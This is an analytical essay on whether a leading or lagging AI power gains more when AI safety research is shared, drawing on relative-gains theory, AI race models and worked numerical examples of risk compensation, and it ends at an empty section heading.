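# Whether a leading or lagging AI power benefits more from shared safety research

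## The question and the opposing answers

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or loss of human control. It produces tests for dangerous abilities, tools for monitoring a system while it works, and training methods that make a system more likely to do what its operators intend. This knowledge crosses borders fairly easily because researchers publish it, engineers take it from one employer to the next, and a government could choose to share it with another.

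The United States and China lead the development of AI and are also military and economic rivals. In late 2026, the United States is ahead by some months. Sharing safety methods may leave both better off, but there is no reason to expect them to benefit equally, and governments that believe they are in a race care about the difference. Some fear that sharing would help China catch up. Others reply that the United States gains too, because a disaster caused by a carelessly built Chinese system would spread beyond China. Who is right depends on how far apart the two states are, how much each already invests in safety, and above all whether the lagging state was holding back development because of the risks or going ahead despite them.

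Safety research can also provide knowledge that helps make models more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method, improves a model's performance as well as its safety. This analysis sets that complication aside unless stated otherwise.

### Terms

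The leader is the state with the more capable best AI system, and the laggard, which some papers call the "follower", is the state behind it. In 2026, the leader is the United States and the laggard is China. Analysts measure the lead either as a gap in capability or as the number of months since the leader had the laggard's current capability. If China's best system this December could do what America's best could do in June, the lead would be six months. Catch-up time is the number of months the laggard would need to draw level if the leader stopped advancing. A laggard six months behind might need only three months to catch up, because it already knows which methods work.

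A state's technical ceiling and its safety limit can each stop it from building a more capable system. The technical ceiling is the most capable system the state can build, regardless of risk. A country already using all its advanced chips on one training run has reached it. The safety limit is the highest risk of disaster the state accepts from its own systems. For instance, a government might forbid any system that its advisers give more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping human control. The safety limit binds when the state could build a more capable system but holds back because of that risk. When the limit does not bind, the state is at its technical ceiling, and reassurance about safety will not make it go faster.

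The shared hazard is the chance of a disaster that harms both countries, whichever one causes it. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in one country and copied itself onto computers around the world would threaten the other within hours.

Enmity is how bad a government thinks it would be for the rival to win, compared with a shared disaster. It is 0 if the government does not mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as the disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies an enmity above 1. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who reasoned this way about AI might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of it to avoid falling behind.

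### Absolute and relative gains

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether a state should accept a bargain that helps its rival more than itself. A state's absolute gain is how much better off it is than before, and its relative gain is how much its position has improved against its rival's. If a trade agreement adds 3 per cent to one country's income and 5 per cent to its neighbour's, both gain absolutely, but the first is worse off relative to the second.

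In the 1980s, neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states look mainly to their absolute gains, and concluded that states can often cooperate even without a world government to enforce their promises. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied for the realists, who see world politics as a struggle for security among states with nobody to protect them. He argued that the institutionalists had misunderstood how this lack of protection discourages cooperation. Because a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow, states behave as "defensive positionalists", Grieco's term for actors who care more about not losing their relative position than about doing well. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's conclusion that such a state will turn down an arrangement that would have brought it "large absolute gains" if it expects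 its partner to gain even more.

Grieco also wrote this down as a formula. Let *V* be the state's own payoff, *W* its partner's, and *k* the state's sensitivity to gaps between them, a number that Grieco takes to be above zero even among allies. The value of the deal to the state is then

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

Lieshout applies the formula to a deal worth 25 to one state (*V*) and 60 to its partner (*W*), a gap of 35. If *k*, the weight the state gives to that gap, is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 24.5 = 0.5 to the state, and it accepts. If *k* is 0.8, the deal is worth −3, and the state gives up a gain of 25 because its partner would gain 60. The state rejects the deal once *k* exceeds *V*/(*W* − *V*), which is about 0.71 here.

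Lieshout's main complaint is that Grieco overlooked what happens if there is no deal. A state may resent that its ally will gain more from an alliance and still sign, because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. For AI, the shared hazard can take the place of the common enemy. In the formula, a benefit that falls equally on both sides raises the absolute gain without changing the relative loss. Suppose the same deal also makes a disaster less likely, and that this is worth 4 units to each side. Both payoffs rise by 4, so the gap is still 35. At a *k* of 0.8, the deal is now worth 29 − 28 = 1 to the reluctant state, which accepts it.

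Most of the later argument has been about how strong the worry is in practice. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) shifted the focus from what states want to the constraints they face. On this view, a state with unchanged preferences will care about a rival's larger gain in some circumstances and ignore it in others. An essay on the website E-IR ties the prospects for cooperation to how much damage war would do. They are poor when fighting would do little damage, because a state has to fear that its rival will turn any advantage into force. Cooperation becomes feasible when war would be ruinous, since the advantage is then harder to use.

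By that rule, two nuclear-armed states should be fairly relaxed about each other's gains unless AI makes force usable again. Analysts disagree about whether it could. Rendall and colleagues report that some worry advanced AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. A government that shares the worry has good reason to watch the gap closely, and one that agrees with Fearon has much less, though either could be wrong about what AI can do.

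The number of competitors and the structure of the underlying game also matter. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters less as the number of competitors grows. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, drew a similar conclusion about trade after the Cold War, when a state that cut off one partner could not be sure of weakening it. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that this reasoning rests on two inaccurate assumptions. The dispute has little bearing on a race with two serious contestants, where Snidal's result supports the pessimists.

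He also found that the worry has much less effect if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. Sharing safety knowledge is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma, because a leader that fears its rival's accidents may be better off giving away a safety method even if it gets nothing in return. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States did this in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.

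Lieshout adds that differences in capability between states make them less sensitive to gaps in payoffs, so very unequal partners should find it easier to cooperate than near-equals. If that carries over to AI, a leader with a long lead can be more generous in sharing safety research than a leader with a short one.

### What a state gains when safety research spreads

Grieco's formula gives each state a single payoff. Safety research requires a finer breakdown because it changes how dangerous a system of a given ability is, which in turn affects how capable a system a cautious government will allow. The breakdown counts four changes for each state.

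| Change | Effect on the state | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own systems become safer | Gain | It does not use up all the added safety by building more capable systems |
| Its rival's systems become safer | Gain, through the shared hazard | The rival does not use up all the added safety that way |
| It can go faster | Gain | Its own safety limit was binding |
| Its rival can go faster | Loss, larger the greater the enmity | The rival's safety limit was binding |

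The only loss from sharing is the rival's extra speed, and whether that occurs depends on what was holding the rival back. If a laggard is already at its safety limit, the most risk its government will accept, and receives a method that halves the risk of any system it builds, its government will approve more capable systems until the risk returns to its previous level. The laggard will then be closer to the leader and just as dangerous as before. This is risk compensation, taking more risk because an activity has become safer, and here it uses up the whole safety gain. If the laggard is instead at its technical ceiling, it is already building the most capable system it can, so it will build the same system at half the risk.

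A state builds AI up to a capability of min(*T*, *S*), where *T* is its technical ceiling and *S* is the capability at which risk reaches its safety limit. Safety knowledge raises *S* but not *T*. A cautious laggard, with *S* below *T*, uses that knowledge to advance faster until it reaches its technical ceiling, and only the remaining benefit makes it safer. For a reckless laggard, with *S* already at or above *T*, the whole benefit is added safety, even if its government doesn't care about safety, as long as it uses the method.

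Suppose, for example, that the race can end in a shared disaster, a win for the leader or a win for the laggard. Each side counts a disaster as a loss of 1, its rival's win as a loss of *e* (its enmity toward the rival), and its own win as 0. Sharing a safety method cuts the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, but it also lets the laggard speed up, so the laggard's chance of winning rises by 5 points and the leader's falls by 3. In hundredths of a disaster, the leader gains 2 − 5*e* and the laggard gains 2 + 3*e*. The laggard therefore benefits at any level of enmity, while the leader benefits only if its own enmity is below 0.4. If the laggard were already at its ceiling and could not speed up, and each side's chance of winning rose by 1 point instead, both would gain 2 − *e*.

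So the leader and the laggard gain equally from the safety part of the benefit, as long as a disaster would hurt both equally. Their total gains differ because of speed and any difference in how much each has to lose. The example also shows when this way of dividing the benefit fails. If enmity is above 1, a government would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. It may then count even the rival's greater safety as a loss, since a rival that avoids its own disaster may go on to win.

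The effects also depend on which state supplies the knowledge. A leader that shares a method it already uses gets nothing new for its own systems. It can gain only if the rival becomes safer, and it risks the rival becoming faster. When the two states develop a method together, or the laggard has found something the leader lacks, both states can become safer and faster, and each is affected by the other's changes as well as its own.

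### The positions in AI policy

Bucknall and colleagues describe the case against sharing without endorsing it. A state that leads, or believes it leads, may refuse to cooperate because its rival could use the results, or the knowledge and resources it received for the joint work, to improve its capabilities relative to the leader's. American leaders have been blunter about the AI race in general. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stresses the importance of measures that speed American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Neither statement is about safety research, and wanting to slow China's AI does not necessarily mean wanting to withhold methods that would make it safer. The American government has also been inconsistent about slowing China. Rendall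 and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, letting Nvidia's powerful H200 chips go to China under certain conditions. Unlike safety methods, more chips directly raise the limit on what a lagging power can build.

Bucknall and colleagues think the danger depends on the kind of research. They judge that rivals can work together more safely on shared protocols and verification (ways to check claims about an AI system or the computing power behind it) than on research infrastructure or tests of dangerous abilities. Checking a claim that both sides already know about reveals little new information, but a general software package for safety experiments might also speed up other research.

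Those who think the leader gains from sharing emphasize the shared hazard. Bucknall and colleagues think a state could share a method that reliably stops AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, if sharing it lowered the risk for the whole world and gave away no sensitive information. Rendall and colleagues go further. They doubt many proposals for controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, but think joint safety research might succeed even if the other initiatives fail. They argue that it would make whoever first deploys such a system more likely to know how to align it, or make it pursue the goals its makers intend. This argument is strong if the first to deploy would use that knowledge. It is weaker if a state that already has the method would skip it to save time, and Rendall and colleagues warn that some developers will take that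 gamble.

A third group wants the leader to keep its lead and use the extra time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in June 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on an AI governance blog, describes a variant in which Washington compensates competitors to keep its lead, for example by giving them narrow AI systems useful mainly for defence in return for credible promises to stop some high-risk development. On this view, anything that speeds up the laggard shortens the lead. But the leader can still share its safety methods with a laggard at its technical ceiling without shortening the lead, because the methods would not speed that laggard up.

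Rendall and colleagues doubt that the months gained by a lead would go to safety. They object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms offered to it, and that an American government would treat safety as an important goal, for which they see little sign in the Trump administration. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, makes a related argument in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that fierce rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that this is already visible among companies. If so, the effort to stay ahead may reduce the caution that the lead was supposed to allow. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps questions the value of delay. Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the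 long, ambiguous period before very advanced AI arrives, when each side is guessing at what the other has, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable.

The laggard has its own reason for suspicion, because a safety agreement may make its inferior position permanent. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers how this might look from Beijing. If China gave up its most advanced AI work in return for benefits, the United States could later break the agreement, keep sole control of the technology and leave China with little. A leader close to overwhelming superiority could break almost any promise with few consequences, which makes its promises hard to believe just when they matter most. This is an American-centred post's guess at Chinese thinking, but official Chinese statements express a related fear. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes exclusive groups that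 obstruct other countries' development of AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Both complaints are about monopoly and restrictions, not about receiving safety research.

"Safety cooperation" can mean sharing methods or sharing rules, which have opposite effects on the laggard's speed. A shared method raises the capability that a cautious laggard can reach at a given risk. A shared rule, such as a common cap on risk, lowers the capability it can reach, and most restricts the state that would have had to take extra risks to catch up. A Chinese official could therefore sensibly want the methods and distrust the rules, while an American official who fears China's progress could want the reverse.

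## A worked example: a cautious laggard and a reckless one

This example uses invented numbers to compare a laggard that was holding back with one that was not. The numbers are not estimates for the United States or China, and only the direction and rough proportions of the results matter.

State *i* fields an AI system of capability *c* and has safety knowledge *s*. The chance that its system causes a shared disaster is *c*/*s* per cent, so doubling capability doubles the danger and doubling safety knowledge halves it. The state builds the most capable system that its technical ceiling and its safety limit both allow. Its payoff is

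*U* = (chance that neither side causes a disaster) × (its share of the two states' total capability).

A payoff of 1 would mean full control and no risk, and a disaster leaves both states with 0. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a payoff of the same form for developers who split their computing power between safety and performance, but also subtracts a separate loss from disaster and the price of the computing power. Those developers adjust to each other's choices. The two states here keep to fixed limits so that the results are easy to check by hand.

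At the start, the leader has a ceiling of 10, safety knowledge of 5 and a limit of 2 per cent. It builds a system of capability 10, the most that its ceiling and its limit each allow. The laggard has a ceiling of 7 and safety knowledge of 2. Then the leader shares its methods, and the laggard's safety knowledge rises to 5.

### The cautious laggard

Suppose the laggard also refuses any risk above 2 per cent. Before the safety research is shared, it stops at a capability of 4, although its engineers could build 7. The leader's payoff is 0.98 × 0.98 × 10/14 = 0.686, and the laggard's is 0.274.

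With the leader's methods, the laggard's limit would allow a capability of 10, but its ceiling keeps it at 7, where its risk is 7/5 = 1.4 per cent. The leader's payoff falls to 0.98 × 0.986 × 10/17 = 0.568 and the laggard's rises to 0.398. The leader loses about a sixth of its earlier payoff, even though the world is a little safer.

The new knowledge first makes the laggard more capable, then safer. As *s* rises from 2 to 3.5, the laggard's capability rises from 4 to 7 and its risk stays at 2 per cent. Its risk falls only as *s* rises from 3.5 to 5. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the same sequence for companies and calls their technical ceiling a "performance boundary". Partial sharing is therefore the worst policy for the leader. Once the laggard has reached its ceiling, sharing more won't reduce the leader's advantage any further and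 will only make the laggard safer.

So far we have assumed that a disaster deprives the leader only of the control it would otherwise have had. If it also does separate harm, such as killing people, the drop in the total chance of disaster, from 3.96 to 3.37 per cent, matters more. The leader breaks even when that harm is 0.1176/0.00588 = 20 times the value of full control, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.05.

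Whether 20 is a lot depends on the kind of disaster a government has in mind. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on the terms of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) assigns a value of 4 to control and 1 to a country's survival apart from control. The separate loss from disaster is then a quarter of the value of control, far less than 20 times it. Gan also says that no evidence guides those two numbers. A government that expected human extinction might well go above 20, while one that expected a grave but recoverable accident probably would not.

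How severe a disaster must be for the leader to break even on sharing also depends heavily on the laggard's ceiling. The break-even severity is 4 with a ceiling of 5, about 10 with a ceiling of 6, and about 38 with a ceiling of 8. A laggard with a ceiling of 10 would use the whole benefit to draw level with the leader at the old 2 per cent risk. Sharing would then not be worthwhile for the leader, however severe the disaster, because the chance of disaster would not have changed.

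### The reckless laggard

Without its limit, and with everything else unchanged, the laggard builds a system of capability 7 even before the leader shares its methods. The risk is 3.5 per cent, and the leader's payoff is already down to 0.556. When the leader shares its methods, the laggard builds the same system at a risk of 1.4 per cent. The leader gains 0.012 and the laggard 0.008. The leader gains more because it holds ten seventeenths of the total capability, so a better chance of avoiding disaster is worth more to it. If disaster also did a separate, equal harm to both, both gains would rise by the same amount.

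The cautious laggard and the reckless one both finish with a capability of 7 and a risk of 1.4 per cent, but they start from different positions. A leader facing a reckless rival has already lost the part of its lead that it would lose by sharing with a cautious one.

The leader gains more only if both systems are dangerous at the same time. Jensen and colleagues also try a version in which only the winner of the contest can cause a disaster. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of capability, the laggard in this example then gains 0.009 and the leader gains nothing, because the laggard's accidents happen only when the leader has already lost. If a disaster also harmed each side beyond the loss of the contest, the leader would gain too, but less than the laggard. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise let the danger depend only on the more capable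 of two competing firms. The assumption of two independent dangers seems to fit better when a system could escape from a laboratory during the race. It fits less well if only the most capable system in the world could cause a disaster.

### A longer lead, and knowledge flowing the other way

If the cautious laggard has a ceiling of 4, its limit and its ceiling stop it at the same point. With the leader's methods, only the ceiling still holds it back, so it stays at 4 while its risk falls from 2 to 0.8 per cent, and both states are better off. This agrees with Lieshout's expectation that very unequal partners find cooperation easier, though the reason here is narrower, since it is only that the laggard cannot build anything more capable. This protection may not last, because a laggard that later acquired the chips for a capability of 7 would still have the safety knowledge and could go straight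 there.

Finally, suppose the laggard has safety research to share. The leader's ceiling is now 14, but its 2 per cent limit keeps it at 10, and the cautious laggard is at 4. The laggard's research raises the leader's safety knowledge from 5 to 6, which lets the leader move up to 12. Neither side's risk changes, so the total to be divided stays the same. The leader gains 0.034 and the laggard loses the same amount.

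| Case | What changes | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious laggard, ceiling 7 | Laggard's capability 4 to 7, risk 2% to 1.4% | 0.686 to 0.568 | 0.274 to 0.398 |
| Reckless laggard, ceiling 7 | Laggard's risk 3.5% to 1.4% | 0.556 to 0.568 | 0.389 to 0.398 |
| Cautious laggard, ceiling 4 | Laggard's risk 2% to 0.8% | 0.686 to 0.694 | 0.274 to 0.278 |
| Leader learns from laggard, leader's ceiling 14 | Leader's capability 10 to 12 | 0.686 to 0.720 | 0.274 to 0.240 |

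Sharing safety research improves the relative position of the side that was held back by its safety limit, whether that side was ahead or behind and whichever side did the research. A side already at the limit of its technical ability gains no advantage.

Joe Carlsmith uses a similar pair of ideas in a series of essays on the alignment problem. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has built so far, even if it could build a more powerful one. Its "safety range" is the most powerful system it could build safely, and progress in safety widens that range.

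### Limits that respond to the rival

Fixed limits are convenient, but a government needs a reason to keep to them. On payoff alone, the cautious laggard should not have stopped at 4. Even with its old safety knowledge, it could have built 7, accepted a 3.5 per cent risk and raised its payoff from 0.274 to 0.389. A limit of 2 per cent makes sense only if disaster brings a separate loss. For a leader with room to go further, 2 per cent would be the best choice at the start if that loss were about 9 times the value of full control. So a leader could have good reasons to be cautious and still put that loss well below the 20 times at which sharing with a cautious laggard benefits it.

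A government with such reasons would probably revise its limit when its rival moved, and at least one company has put a similar rule in writing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for catastrophic risks, the American AI company Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It says it would also consider pausing in other circumstances. Its earlier policy implied a pause whenever it could not keep risk acceptable, although an escape clause made an exception for cases where competitors were less careful. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now starts from a lower level of protection and strengthens it if others do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

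Suppose the leader has a ceiling of 14 and drops its limit once the cautious laggard reaches 7. It then builds 14, at a risk of 2.8 per cent. Its payoff is 0.639, more than the 0.568 it would get by staying at 10 but less than the 0.686 it had before. The laggard ends up with 0.319, losing most of its gain. The total chance of disaster is now 4.2 per cent, slightly higher than before the leader shared anything. The shared method made the laggard's systems safer, but the leader reacted to the laggard's progress by taking more risk itself, which more than offset the improvement.

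The reaction could also go the other way. Anthropic promises that if strong evidence shows all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay its highly capable models until it has contained the risk at least as well. Under a rule like that, a laggard that visibly adopts good methods gives the leader a reason to stay careful.

The laggard's caution may also depend on the gap. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study, the firm behind always races, while the firm ahead stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. This laggard counts as reckless while it is behind, whatever it would do after catching up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a different result for states. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless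 it catches up, whereas a close and very hostile laggard cuts corners. A long lead would then limit how much shared methods can speed up the laggard, because it keeps the laggard's ceiling low, but it would also make the laggard more cautious, and cautious laggards are the kind that speed up.

### A laggard that is only partly cautious

Most real developers probably fall between the two laggards. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* assumes a developer with a limited willingness to give up usefulness for safety, because it is in a hurry or cares less about the risk than its critics do. If the laggard in the example accepts a 3 per cent risk, it builds 6 before the sharing and 7 afterwards. The leader then loses only 0.026, and breaks even when the separate harm from disaster is about 1.6 times the value of full control, compared with 20 times when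 the laggard's limit is 2 per cent. Above a limit of about 3.3 per cent, the leader gains even if disaster carries no separate harm. A fairly small difference in the laggard's caution therefore decides whether the leader gains, and a foreign government would find that difference hard to observe.

Redwood Research doubts that percentage caps like this will govern AI companies. If a regulator did impose one, Redwood expects the official risk assessments to be wrong and the true risk to be well above the permitted figure. That would strengthen the case for sharing. If the cautious laggard's systems are twice as dangerous as its government believes, the same methods remove twice as much risk, so the leader's break-even cost falls from 20 to about 9.5.

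A technical ceiling is not absolute either. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that models a single AI laboratory, also has capability rise in step with safety work until it reaches a ceiling and stops. The essay calls this abrupt change implausible. Making aircraft 1 per cent safer would probably make pilots a little more careless, though by less than 1 per cent. Modeling Cooperation adds that safer technology may encourage developers to look for ways to raise the ceiling.

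In the reckless case, such seepage would matter a lot to a leader that cares only about control. Its gain of 0.012 disappears if the laggard's capability rises by about 5 per cent, from 7 to about 7.4. A leader that puts the separate loss from disaster at 9 times the value of full control could tolerate far more seepage. It would still be better off after sharing even if the reckless laggard caught up at 10, because the laggard's risk would have fallen from 3.5 to 2 per cent.

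## Models in which each side chooses its risk once

Governments watch their rivals when deciding how much risk to accept. In several models, both sides make this decision, usually once and at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. None of these models directly calculates how the benefit of a safety advance divides between a leader and a laggard, but the division can be calculated from their rules, and it depends on which side initially lacked the advance.

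### Safety that depends on the lead

Most of this work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is its enmity toward other teams.

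Suppose there are two states and both know the lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping to just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

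With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so it wins the race but has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Doubling the lead cuts that risk to 20 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 removes it. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation shows that only the laggard's affects this result. The more the laggard minds losing, the more risk the leader has to take to stay ahead.

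Armstrong and colleagues do not consider what happens when safety requires a smaller loss of score, so the rest of this calculation is an inference from their rules. Suppose each unit of safety lowers either side's score by *q* units instead of 1. The leader's safety then becomes Δ/(*qe*), so halving *q* raises safety as much as doubling the lead. In the example, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader gains 0.4 and the laggard 0.2, because the laggard benefits only from a safer victory by its rival, which it values less than its own.

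How much a cheaper safety method helps depends on the size of the lead. If the two states are level, the leader's safety is 0 whatever safety costs, so a cheaper method helps neither state. If the lead is already larger than *e*, the leader is completely safe and can't become safer. Halving the cost helps most when the lead is half of *e*.

When a leader shares a method it already has, only the laggard's cost of safety falls. If safety costs the leader *q*₁ and the laggard *q*₂, the same reasoning gives *s* = Δ/(*q*₁ − *q*₂(1 − *e*)), or 1 if the denominator is zero or negative or the result is larger than 1. In the table, the lead is still 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, and the method halves the cost of safety.

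| Who has the cheaper method | Leader's safety, which is also its payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Laggard only | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Leader only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.40 |

When a leader that has the method gives it to the laggard, both end up worse off. Before the transfer, the laggard can overtake a completely safe leader only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, and winning that way is worth less to it than the 0.5 it gets from the leader's safe victory. After the transfer, it can win with a safety of 0.6, so the leader has to lower its own safety to deter it. The transfer only makes the laggard a stronger challenger, because the laggard never builds the winning system.

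This result depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the laggard's own accidents could also harm the leader, sharing would have a benefit that the model leaves out. The result is still a reason for caution about sharing with laggards that would compete harder if they could do so more safely.

### Luck, and accidents by the loser

In that model, the side with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" measure is how strongly an advantage in performance affects the chance of winning. When decisiveness is zero, both sides are equally likely to win, and at the other extreme the model becomes the one above. For that extreme, the paper gives payoffs of Δ/*e* for the leader and (1 − *e*)Δ/*e* for the laggard. These payoffs are the closest this literature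 comes to a published split between leader and laggard, but they describe the whole race, not the effect of a safety advance.

The race is generally safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances only slightly. As decisiveness (how strongly a small edge determines the winner) approaches zero, both states choose complete safety, so a method that makes safety easier to achieve can improve little. Shared safety research therefore matters most when a small edge is likely to decide the race.

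Knowing the size of the lead can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states cut more corners when they find they are close than when they find they are far apart. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Each side would probably learn something from joint safety research about how advanced the other is. By this reasoning, that would help if the lead is long, but would be dangerous if the race is close and a small edge decides it.

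Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the chance of disaster. Each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so both take less care. In the version where neither state knows even its own capability, their formula implies that shifting responsibility from the winner alone to both sides equally reduces safety by 45 per cent at an enmity of 0.9, unless both were already completely safe.

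*Information in risky technology races*, a summary for a general audience, suggests that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. The policy debate is mostly about whether the United States should give safety methods to China. On this argument, what American laboratories learn from Chinese safety research could matter at least as much.

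Their model also treats a rival's safety techniques separately from its attitude to disaster. A state that fears disaster chooses less safety when its rival is less afraid than when its rival is equally afraid. The leader would therefore benefit if the laggard came to fear disaster more, even if they shared no techniques.

### How a shared breakthrough gets used up

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* opens with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before. The model behind the app, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe (2022), attributes this to risk compensation.

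Before the breakthrough, each developer raises performance until the advantage of going further no longer justifies the added danger. The new method makes its current system safer, but also reduces the danger added by further performance gains. The developer and its rivals therefore raise performance again, partly because each fears falling behind, until the added danger is once more as great as the advantage justifies. By then, as Modeling Cooperation explains, the extra risk they have taken may have cancelled out the whole safety benefit. In rare cases total risk can end up higher than before, though Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind that result too restrictive to apply in practice.

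*Notes on risk compensation* models a single laboratory with capability *C* that does an amount *S* of safety work. Its chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−*C*/*S*), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. Its payoff is that chance multiplied by *C* + *b*, where *b* is how much better life without AI is than the disaster. Its best choice of capability is *S* − *b*. If *b* is 0, the laboratory sets capability equal to safety work, so its chance of avoiding disaster stays at 37 per cent however much safety work it does.

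If *b* is 1, more safety work makes disaster more likely. When *S* rises from 2 to 4, the laboratory raises its chosen capability from 1 to 3, and its risk rises from 39 to 53 per cent. It had been holding back because it had something to lose, and the new safety knowledge gives it less reason to do so. But if its technical ceiling is 1, the same safety work cuts its risk from 39 to 22 per cent.

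The essay suggests that *b* may be higher in the United States than in China because Americans are richer. If so, American developers would convert more of a given safety advance into capability than Chinese developers, and the leader would be the one that speeds up. But Chinese decision-makers may value life without AI just as highly.

The essay's formula also shows how the benefit divides in a race between two such developers, although the essay does not include this calculation. The calculation assumes that each side cares only about its share of total capability and that either side's disaster ruins both. Each side's *C*/*S* then equals its rival's share of total capability. These shares add up to 1, so the chance of avoiding disaster is always 37 per cent, however much safety knowledge either side has. If the leader's *S* is 5 and the laggard's is 2, the leader holds 61 per cent of total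 capability. If the laggard's *S* rises to 5, each holds half. The leader's payoff then falls from 0.225 to 0.184, and the laggard's rises by the same amount, from 0.143 to 0.184.

If the laggard has a ceiling of 1, slightly below what it would otherwise have built, it builds the same system when its *S* rises from 2 to 5, and the leader has no reason to change its own. The chance of avoiding disaster rises from 42 to 57 per cent. The leader gains 0.095 and the laggard 0.053. So the contrast between cautious and reckless laggards in the worked example appears even when both states choose their risk freely rather than under fixed safety limits.

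Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety advances are most useful where developers care least about safety, because those developers are already at their technical ceilings. More cautious developers are still below their ceilings and first use an advance to reach them, as the cautious laggard did in the worked example.

It is uncertain how much compensation to expect in practice. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, an early study of car safety found that drivers offset most of the improvement, but many later studies in other areas found little or no effect. The evidence is strongest for NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, where driving slightly faster can win the race. Rivalry over AI looks more like NASCAR than like commuting. However, one reader objected that AI developers were not holding back much, which would leave them no caution to give up when safety improved.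 The author largely agreed about the present but thought there was a good chance this would change. There are signs of such a change. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. If they do slow down, American developers will have more room to speed up when safety improves.

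The essay recommends work that makes the systems developers are about to deploy much safer without doing the same for the more capable ones they are holding back. A leader worried about losing its lead could apply the same principle to what it shares, starting with methods that work on the laggard's current systems but do little for its next ones.

### Helping the careful or the careless

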